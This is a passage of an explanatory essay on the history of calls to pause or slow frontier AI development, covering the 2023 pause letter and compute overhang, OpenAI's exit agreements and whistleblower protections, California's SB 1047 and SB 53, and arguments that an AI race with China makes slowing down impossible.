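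The figure of 2.2 is an upper limit in that it assumes companies keep adding chips at the full rate, even though they can't use them for larger models, and can put all the extra chips into a single run as soon as the pause ends. A large run also takes months, so the new ability would not arrive immediately.

It is too low in another respect, because it counts only computing power. Researchers would keep finding better training methods during a pause that covered only the largest runs. If those methods tripled the value of each unit of computing power every year, the combined growth over six months would be about 3.9-fold.

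The objection gets much stronger as the pause gets longer. If growth is fivefold a year, a two-year pause would allow a 25-fold jump, and a five-year pause a jump of more than 3,000-fold. So the objection is a serious argument against a pause of several years that ends all at once, but a fairly weak one against the six months the 2023 letter asked for.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* disputes the assumption that growth would continue during a pause. Companies would have less reason to invest in chips, factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. A sharp jump would require all of these to keep growing, because each is a bottleneck. This reply works best for a long pause that covers most AI work. Over six months, with ChatGPT still on sale and in demand, investors would have had little reason to stop buying chips. A moratorium like Yudkowsky's would reduce the problem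 differently, by limiting chips as well as training.

In recent models, a pause can lower or raise risk depending on when it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that learns nothing during a pause but resumes with more computing power, so it passes through the later stages faster. It is exposed to danger while it waits, but for less time afterwards. In the paper's example, these effects cancel out if the pause starts 12.8 months into the period of rapid progress, and a later pause raises the total risk. If danger rises more than proportionally with speed, however, the faster catch-up could add risk. The paper identifies this as the overhang worry, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have raised.

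Stockpiled computing power also makes cheating easier. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. After both have paused for 24 months, catching up takes 5.7 months, so inspectors would have less than half the time to discover a violation. Both papers depend on assumed rates of progress and danger. They are useful mainly for showing that an agreement meant to last for years has to cover chips as well as training runs.

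### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun for work on neural networks, did not sign the March letter. On 1 May 2023 he confirmed that he had left Google after a decade of part-time work. CNN reported that he left to speak freely about the dangers of AI, not to criticise the company. He thought Google had acted responsibly.

Hinton changed his mind because AI models had improved faster than he expected, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*. He told the New York Times that it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from misusing the technology. He also argued that researchers should slow AI development until they better understood the risks, SiliconANGLE reported in *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023). He did not tie the slowdown to six months or any particular model.

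Part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself that someone else would have done it without him, but he called this "the normal excuse". Vinge had made much the same argument for why bans must fail.

Hinton's departure made the warnings harder to dismiss as the opinion of outsiders. The Associated Press's *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) noted that famous people had been raising concerns for months, but insiders' concerns were getting particular attention. Hinton knew as much as anyone about how neural networks learn, but that expertise was less useful for predicting what criminals or governments would do with them.

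### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* in the New York Times (Roose, 2023). They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

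Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Mostaque, and professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing as well. No leader from Meta signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the trouble with false names.

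Few people from the leading laboratories signed the March letter, which would have paused work on their next models. It would have affected OpenAI first, since OpenAI had built GPT-4. Altman could not have signed it in good faith without halting his company's plans, whereas the May statement committed him to nothing. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he had kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it, and that a menu of 30 proposals "dilutes the message".

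Bill Gates had opposed the six-month pause, as ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) reported, but he signed the May statement. The texts differ enough to allow this, since a person could believe that AI might cause extinction and that a pause would not help.

The remedies the company heads had in mind would have let training continue. Altman had told a Senate committee that month that the risks justified government intervention, and he supported licences for makers of the largest models. He and two colleagues also proposed an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy, and cooperation between the leading developers.

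Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. It became harder to claim that only a few eccentrics feared extinction. Their signatures are much weaker evidence that the companies would slow down, since signing didn't require them to spend time or money or give up any models.

### After the six months

No company paused. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had helped organise the letter. In March 2024 he wrote in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up, with vast investments in infrastructure for larger models.

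Musk announced his own frontier AI company, xAI, in July 2023, less than four months after he signed. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* had already complained that the letter mainly targeted OpenAI and would give other companies time to catch up, including some that employed signatories. The institute had replied that six months was too short for them to catch up. Musk's new company makes his signature look self-interested, though he may have decided to compete only after it was clear that nobody would stop. It has little bearing on the motives of the academics who signed, most of whom had no rival model to build.

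Tegmark told Albergotti in September 2023 that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe asking whether to slow down, and that the letter's success at this had overwhelmed him. This only partly matches what the institute wrote in March 2023, when its answers to questions mentioned building political will but described the "central hope" as companies taking a pause to coordinate on safety.

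Governments did become more active. US senators held hearings, and President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. At a British summit in November 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, promising to cooperate on safe AI. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024. Aguirre listed these as progress since the letter, but ChatGPT's popularity, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement also added to the pressure on governments, and the European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021. The letter probably made the subject easier to discuss, but it is unclear how much of the legislation it caused.

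Some signatories were dissatisfied six months later. The psychologist Gary Marcus complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Aguirre still saw almost no legal liability for companies whose systems people misused.

By then Tegmark was asking for a different kind of pause. An agency would approve AI systems the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, so a company would have to wait until it had proved its model safe. He told the Guardian, in remarks reported by The Decoder, that agreeing on the standards "will naturally cause the pause".

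Albergotti objected that by the time a model can be tested, someone has already built it. Tegmark answered that governments also control dangerous biological research before it yields a product. He said they could start by monitoring the buyers of large numbers of AI chips, whose data centres are visible from space. But he was alarmed by efforts to make models smaller and more efficient, which would eventually let people build powerful systems without data centres that are so easy to spot.

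## 2024: employees ask to be allowed to warn the public

Only the people who work at an AI company know how its new model behaves and how carefully the company tested it. In 2024, some of them said they could not tell anyone what they knew.

OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to keep quiet. The company paid them largely in equity, a share in its ownership that they earned in instalments. Once an instalment has vested, employees normally consider it theirs to keep, like salary already paid.

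### What leaving OpenAI could cost

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), a report published by the news site Vox on 17 May 2024, described the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. Its non-disparagement clause barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and they could not admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke its terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

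Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign when he left OpenAI in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He believed that refusing meant giving up his equity, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. The next day Sam Altman admitted that the exit papers threatened to cancel vested equity, apologised, and wrote that he had not known about the threat. Documents that Vox published on 22 May made his denial harder to believe. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose the equity. Altman had signed the 2023 founding papers of the company that held the staff's equity, and these contained the same 60-day rule. His signature doesn't prove that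 he read the rule, but as chief executive he was responsible for it.

OpenAI also pressured departing employees by limiting their time to decide. In two cases it gave them seven days to sign and resisted when they asked for more time to find a lawyer. When one man got legal advice and refused to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him he could not take part in future share sales. OpenAI was a private company, and staff could generally sell their shares only at sales it arranged, so he might have kept his equity but never been able to sell it. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity could still be true.

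On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers, according to NBC Los Angeles. It removed the non-disparagement clause from the standard papers and released former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that a majority of past employees were released. On share sales, OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that it did not expect this to change. It did not promise this, and its papers still let it choose who could sell.

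### The end of the Superalignment team

Piper's report came out in mid-May 2024, the same week that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike resigned. They led Superalignment, a team OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. After they resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

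Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." On 17 May he explained that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He called building machines smarter than people inherently dangerous, but he urged OpenAI's employees to change its culture and did not ask the company to stop. Sutskever, by contrast, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

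*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) supported Leike's complaint about computing power. About six anonymous sources said that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Five of them said the problem got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and soon had to take him back. Another said there had been a shortage from the start.

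OpenAI had never told the team how it would count the 20 per cent. One source pointed out that the team might get 1 or 2 per cent in each of the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. OpenAI could therefore give the team very little in the first year without clearly breaking its promise. It disbanded the team before that year ended.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. Part of their disagreement with him was about method, because they wanted to rely more on testing the models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Testing works while people can judge what a system is doing, but OpenAI had created the Superalignment team because it expected people to lose that ability with systems much smarter than themselves.

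### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

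The signatories listed loss of control, possibly ending in human extinction, among the risks of AI, but they did not ask for a slowdown. They argued that companies know a great deal about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They said that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account until governments oversee them effectively, but that confidentiality agreements allow employees to complain only to their own company.

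They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Allow staff to raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
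4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth commitment is the most demanding for a company, because an employee might misjudge a risk and publish something useful to a competitor or an attacker. The signatories tried to limit this by accepting that employees should use an anonymous channel first, once an adequate one exists. They did not explain who would decide that the channel had failed. In practice the employee usually would, and the company might well disagree.

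They also said existing law did not help, because whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal. Suppose an engineer found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the company planned to release it anyway. If no law required the company to test for this or to hold the model back, the engineer would have no offence to report.

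A week before the letter, OpenAI had announced a new Safety and Security Committee, an step VentureBeat described as the company's attempt to meet such concerns on its own terms. Many of the committee's members sat on OpenAI's board, so it was not the independent channel that the signatories wanted. In August a spokesperson said that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial. Only the company's changes to its exit papers in May had partly met any of the four requests.

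The signatories did not describe any particular dangerous incident, but two of them did in August. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, alleged that GPT-4 was deployed in India in violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures, and that OpenAI had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They conceded that no catastrophe had followed, but thought this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

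### California's SB 1047

Saunders and Kokotajlo were writing in support of Senate Bill 1047, by California state senator Scott Wiener. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, developers would also have had to assess a model's risks, add reasonable safeguards and undergo outside audits before release. The bill would have prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A developer that could not meet these conditions would have had to wait, though the bill did not impose a pause.

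The bill would also have let employees tell the state's attorney general or labour commissioner about a model capable of causing critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. The Markup (2024) reported that a committee recommended widening this protection in June, shortly after the Right to Warn letter, and that lawmakers then did so.

On 9 September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signatories, who included Leike and Hinton, called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their strongest models could cause severe harm. They gave biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure as examples, stressing misuse more than loss of control.

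OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter signed by Kwon, it supported the aim of safe development but argued that national security should be left to the federal government, which has the experts and the intelligence agencies. OpenAI (2024) also warned that state laws would form a patchwork and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

Saunders and Kokotajlo answered that the federal efforts OpenAI mentioned did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. Leaving California would not have exempted a company from the bill, which covered anyone doing business in the state. A company could have withheld its models from Californians, but that would have been expensive because the market is so large. OpenAI's argument for federal rules was reasonable in principle, but it depended on those rules existing, and in January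 2025 President Trump revoked one of its main examples, President Biden's executive order on AI.

The companies disagreed about the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then concluded that it was probably beneficial on balance. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed such laws for much the same reasons they had opposed the 2023 pause.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. But he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought a law for California alone might be justified. His point about smaller models is a reason to regulate them too, but it does little to show that the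 largest should be exempt.

### What became law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier models. On 29 September 2025, he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so it too selects models by the size of the training run.

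SB 53 is milder in other ways. It does not prohibit dangerous releases or require outside audits. Large developers must publish their safety procedures, and all frontier developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.

The law's whistleblower provisions took effect on 1 January 2026 and partly fill the gap that the Right to Warn signatories had described. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incidents covered include a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

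The main weakness is that these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same danger would not qualify. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that the final text protected "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company". California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees, and it is more useful than in 2024 because breaking the rules in SB 53 now violates state law.

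SB 53 protects employees who report concerns to the authorities or within the company. SB 1047 would have protected only disclosures to officials. So employees still have no special protection if they take their concerns to a journalist, which helps to explain why the people who described unreleased models to Mills in 2026 did not give their names. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of serious dangers even if no law has been broken.

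### Whether the leavers spoke for anyone else

People who resign in protest are almost by definition more critical than their colleagues, and only 13 people signed. When the board fired Altman in 2023, OpenAI's staff rebelled until he came back, so most evidently preferred him to the board. Some critics also had other interests. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic, a competitor, later in May 2024.

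Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the company's roughly 30 long-term safety staff were still there in August 2024. By his estimate, nearly half had left within months. He said that he could not speak for everyone's reasons, but he thought people were "individually giving up".

The exit terms also make a count of critics misleading. Before late May 2024, former employees who criticised OpenAI risked losing equity that could be worth millions. Most of those Vox describes gave in and signed the terms, so their silence is poor evidence that they were satisfied. More people spoke out once the threat was gone. For instance, Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former employees asked to file a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The brief accused the company of abandoning its non-profit mission.

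Kokotajlo's willingness to give up most of his family's wealth is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right when he told Goldman that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI. The number of colleagues who agreed with him matters more for that forecast than for the claims about exit terms, which Vox confirmed from OpenAI's own documents.

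## 2025: the claim that advanced AI cannot be stopped

Someone can accept every warning about advanced AI and still reject a slowdown because they think nobody could bring one about. Few people say this so bluntly. Executives and officials more often speak of a race and assume it will continue.

In January 2025, just after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The investor Marc Andreessen had already written, in an essay against safety regulation, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". At the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, US Vice-President JD Vance told other governments that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United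 States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration.

In May, Sam Altman asked US senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and senators from both parties said at the hearing that America had to beat China, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI plan. The administration called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025).

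The claim that advanced AI cannot be stopped combines four arguments: that technology advances whatever people decide, that investors have already committed the money, that another company would carry on if one stopped, and that China would carry on if the United States stopped. If the first were true, any law to control technology would be pointless. The arguments about rival companies and China are weaker, because they don't rule out a slowdown that everyone joins.

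### Technology follows its own course

In *The sound of inevitability*, the software developer Tom Renner (2025) compares the claim that advanced AI cannot be stopped to the debating trick of winning a conversation by setting its terms. Once listeners accept that a certain future is coming, they can dismiss anyone who wants a different one, and the only question left is how to adapt. He calls this "inevitabilism", a word he takes from the scholar Shoshana Zuboff.

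Some of Renner's examples support his argument slightly better than others. He quotes Mark Zuckerberg's prediction that people will coexist with AI as its collaborators, "not as its masters", which treats the future as settled. Andrew Ng's remark that AI is the new electricity, which he also quotes, is a weaker example because governments regulate electricity closely. Renner also doubts that language models are the future. Models have become much stronger since he wrote, which weakens that doubt but not his point that people have a choice.

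Calling advanced AI inevitable also leaves open when it will arrive. Machines may well surpass people at some point in the next million years, but it doesn't follow that they must do so in the next ten. *On Inevitability*, an essay posted in August 2026, therefore asks anyone who makes the claim to specify a number of years. Over a short period the claim looks doubtful, because so few people can advance the state of the art. The essay counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars and hire from the same small group of researchers. Google and several others would dispute that count, but the list would still be short if it included them.

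Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had collected historical evidence against the claim before the 2023 pause letter. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) noticed that people who feared extinction were willing to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution or for ethical reasons. She did not compare each one with AI, which limits how much can be concluded from them.

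| Technology | What people did | Likeness to frontier AI | Difference from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strep A vaccines | US regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s | Waiting may have cost many lives | No country feared losing power to a rival by waiting |
| Nuclear power | Regulators and protesters slowed construction | Sites are large, expensive and visible | Other fuels could do the same job |
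| Recombinant DNA | Biologists halted some experiments, then wrote rules | The researchers raised the alarm themselves | Far less money was at stake |
| Genetic changes to babies | Most countries hold back, and China jailed a scientist who went ahead | A country might gain by going ahead alone | Any gain would take a generation to appear |
| Nuclear weapons | Most countries never built them | They offer a military advantage | Governments build them, not private firms |

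None of these technologies promised both quick private profit and military power, as frontier AI does. Nuclear weapons came closest on military power, and the strongest countries built thousands of them. The cases do show that people don't always build whatever is valuable. Genetic changes to babies are especially useful evidence, because countries held back without a treaty even though each might have gained an advantage. But most of the cases show delay or limited spread, and few show people giving up a technology for good.

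Grace also points out that useful technologies can go undeveloped even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. Those forces are unusually strong for AI, but people still tend to make the mistakes she warns about, treating any pressure to build as unlimited and any rule that misses one project as worthless.

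Part of the confusion comes from the word "AI". The computer scientist Virginia Dignum complained in a Carnegie Council interview that people equate AI with the newest language models, although the field is much wider. A country could decline to build superintelligence and still use AI to read medical scans, so the rapid spread of useful AI products doesn't show that superintelligence has to follow.

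### Investors have already committed the money

In January 2025 several technology companies announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, with Trump's endorsement. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that the supposed need to stay competitive in a race serves to justify spending on this scale and helps companies shape the rules that apply to them. *The inevitability fetish*, a 2026 essay, argues that technology companies have to tell investors that AI is inevitable, because otherwise few would put billions into products whose uses are still unclear.

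In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay predicting a race to AGI and calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. According to Transformer, it now manages over $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a financial reason to want others to believe his forecast, but that doesn't make the forecast insincere, since someone who believed it would invest the same way.

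The money already committed to AI makes a slowdown harder, but not impossible. Plans for data centres that have not been built can still be changed, and finished data centres can run existing models. However much a company has already spent, it has a financial reason to train a stronger model only if it expects that model to earn more. Companies with debts and long leases do need that income, and shareholders who paid for rapid growth would lose money if growth stopped, so both would have a strong reason to lobby against limits. But if investors came to believe that governments would enforce a limit, they would have less reason to fund the models it prohibited.

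### Another company would carry on

For a company acting alone, this is a serious argument. Its strength depends on how much a company gains by being the only one to race. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between holding back and racing. The points below are invented and count everything each company cares about, including its own safety.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
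| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 point by racing and none by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 1 point each, although they would have had 3 each if both had held back.

Inspections alone would not solve this, because A would still gain a point by racing even if it knew for certain that B was holding back. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing would make holding back the better choice whatever B did.

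Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2 points, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it built. If B races, A should still race. But if B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, with 3 points instead of 2. So A has to estimate the probability *p* that B will hold back:

- Holding back is worth 3*p* on average.
- Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 1 + *p*.
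- Holding back is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which means that *p* is above 50 per cent.

If A thinks B is 60 per cent likely to hold back, holding back is worth 1.8 points to A and racing is worth 1.6. At 40 per cent, holding back is worth 1.2 points and racing 1.4. Two companies that would both prefer to stop could therefore go on racing only because neither trusts the other. Verification is very valuable here, because good evidence that the other side has stopped gives each company enough reason to stop too. When racing alone is worth 4 points, verification helps only if someone can also punish cheating.

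In Grace's own games, the value of racing depends on the danger. In one of them, a company gives up 1 point to build AI, and takes 10 points from its rival if it builds alone. If anyone builds, there is a chance, which Grace sets at 50 per cent, of a catastrophe in which everyone loses 10 points instead. A lone builder then loses 1 point on average, so each company should do whatever it expects the other to do.

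By the same arithmetic, building is always better if the chance of catastrophe is below 45 per cent, and never better if it is above 90 per cent. In between, each company should copy the other. As Grace warns, these numbers are made up, and extinction would surely be more than ten times as bad as the expense of the research. If a catastrophe subtracts 100 points instead of 10, building alone becomes worse than not building once the chance of catastrophe passes about 8 per cent.

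This helps explain why people who agree about their competitors can disagree about racing. An executive who thinks the company's own model will almost certainly be safe sees a large benefit in racing while competitors hold back. Someone who expects a 20 per cent chance of disaster may see hardly any.

In a more elaborate model, Grace found a case where a company should put all its effort into safety even though its rival is racing and AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. This is because the model assumes that half of the company's safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. The result depends heavily on that assumption, and a rival in a hurry might ignore the work.

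### China would carry on

The argument about China is much the same, except that no court or regulator has authority over both countries. In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times, Vance said he did not know whether the United States could pause, because China might not. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, used the argument against existing rules, complaining that President Biden's order on AI had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

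Companies have long found the argument useful. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one of them later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", Transformer reported. In 2018 Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its case for looser copyright rules. The companies' motives are a reason to check the claim, but they do not make it false.

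Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has questioned the claim for years. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that the language of a race could encourage companies to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. In a later paper, quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the US–China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He argued that a race needs two competitors who are trying to win, and that those racing to AGI are mostly American companies.

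An article in Transformer sets out the evidence, drawing on a paper that its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. In 2017 China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. But its more recent AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The state also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious national AGI project would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want AGI, but they are working with much less money. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

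This is fairly good evidence that China was not publicly racing to superintelligence. It is weaker evidence about secret plans, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) limits its similar conclusion to how China talks and behaves in public. Even if China is not racing, America could lose its lead by pausing, because Chinese companies that mainly want cheap, useful models could still overtake competitors who had stopped. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence counts against the idea that China is set on dominating the world through AI, but much less against the idea that it would keep developing AI during an American pause.

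How much a pause in training stronger models would set the United States back depends on what winning the AI race means. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to reach AGI first, while Sacks said that winning means a world that "runs on the American technology stack". A pause would threaten Aschenbrenner's goal far more than Sacks's, since American companies could keep selling their existing models. But according to an article in Lawfare, the race has no finish line, because military uses keep accumulating and knowledge about AI leaks quickly.

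The best argument for staying ahead is Aschenbrenner's, that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make AI safe at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack before America reached superintelligence, and that the US government would use its lead for safety. They write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for this. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* gives a small example of the risk of conflict. It describes an exercise in Paris where former officials and researchers played out a future AI rivalry. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

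Grace wrote that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is well placed to propose that both countries slow down. Whether China would do so depends partly on whether its own leaders fear losing control of AI.

Chinese officials have commented several times since American company heads asked for a slower pace in September 2026. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reported that the state-backed Global Times called Dario Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on technology exports to China, so both were responding to a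 proposal that would have contained China as well as slowed AI. They might respond differently to equal limits on both countries.

A day later Guo sounded more worried. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), he urged countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" and said no country or company could solve the problem alone. He wanted the United Nations to take the main role. Chinese authorities had just published a third version of their AI safety framework, with an updated list of risks. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* reported that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had recently warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security and critical infrastructure. But the same Bulgarian report describes Beijing as strict at home and still unwilling to accept outside limits on development.

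The two governments agreed later that month to hold talks on AI. On 16 November another spokesperson, Mao Ning, again called for international cooperation and said Beijing was in contact with Washington about a possible summit, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). No official agreed to slow down in any of these statements.

Chinese researchers disagree with one another, as Western ones do. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, and Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, both think that true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world, so they have less reason to expect it from ever larger language models. Two Chinese scientists joined Senator Bernie Sanders on a panel in Washington about international cooperation, and American conservatives criticised him for it. At a Shanghai conference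 in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant pointed out that the American plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made things harder for people in China who wanted safeguards. This is only one remark, but it supports the Cambridge essayists' warning, in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, that talk of a race can help bring one about.

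### Where the claim is right

The claim that advanced AI is inevitable is more convincing over decades than over a few years. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so even a well-enforced agreement might only postpone it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt, similarly predicted in a passage quoted by Grace that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.

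The claim also describes recent behaviour quite well. No company paused in 2023. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw two barely controlled races that June, one between companies and one between superpowers, limited only by money and physics. No one can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

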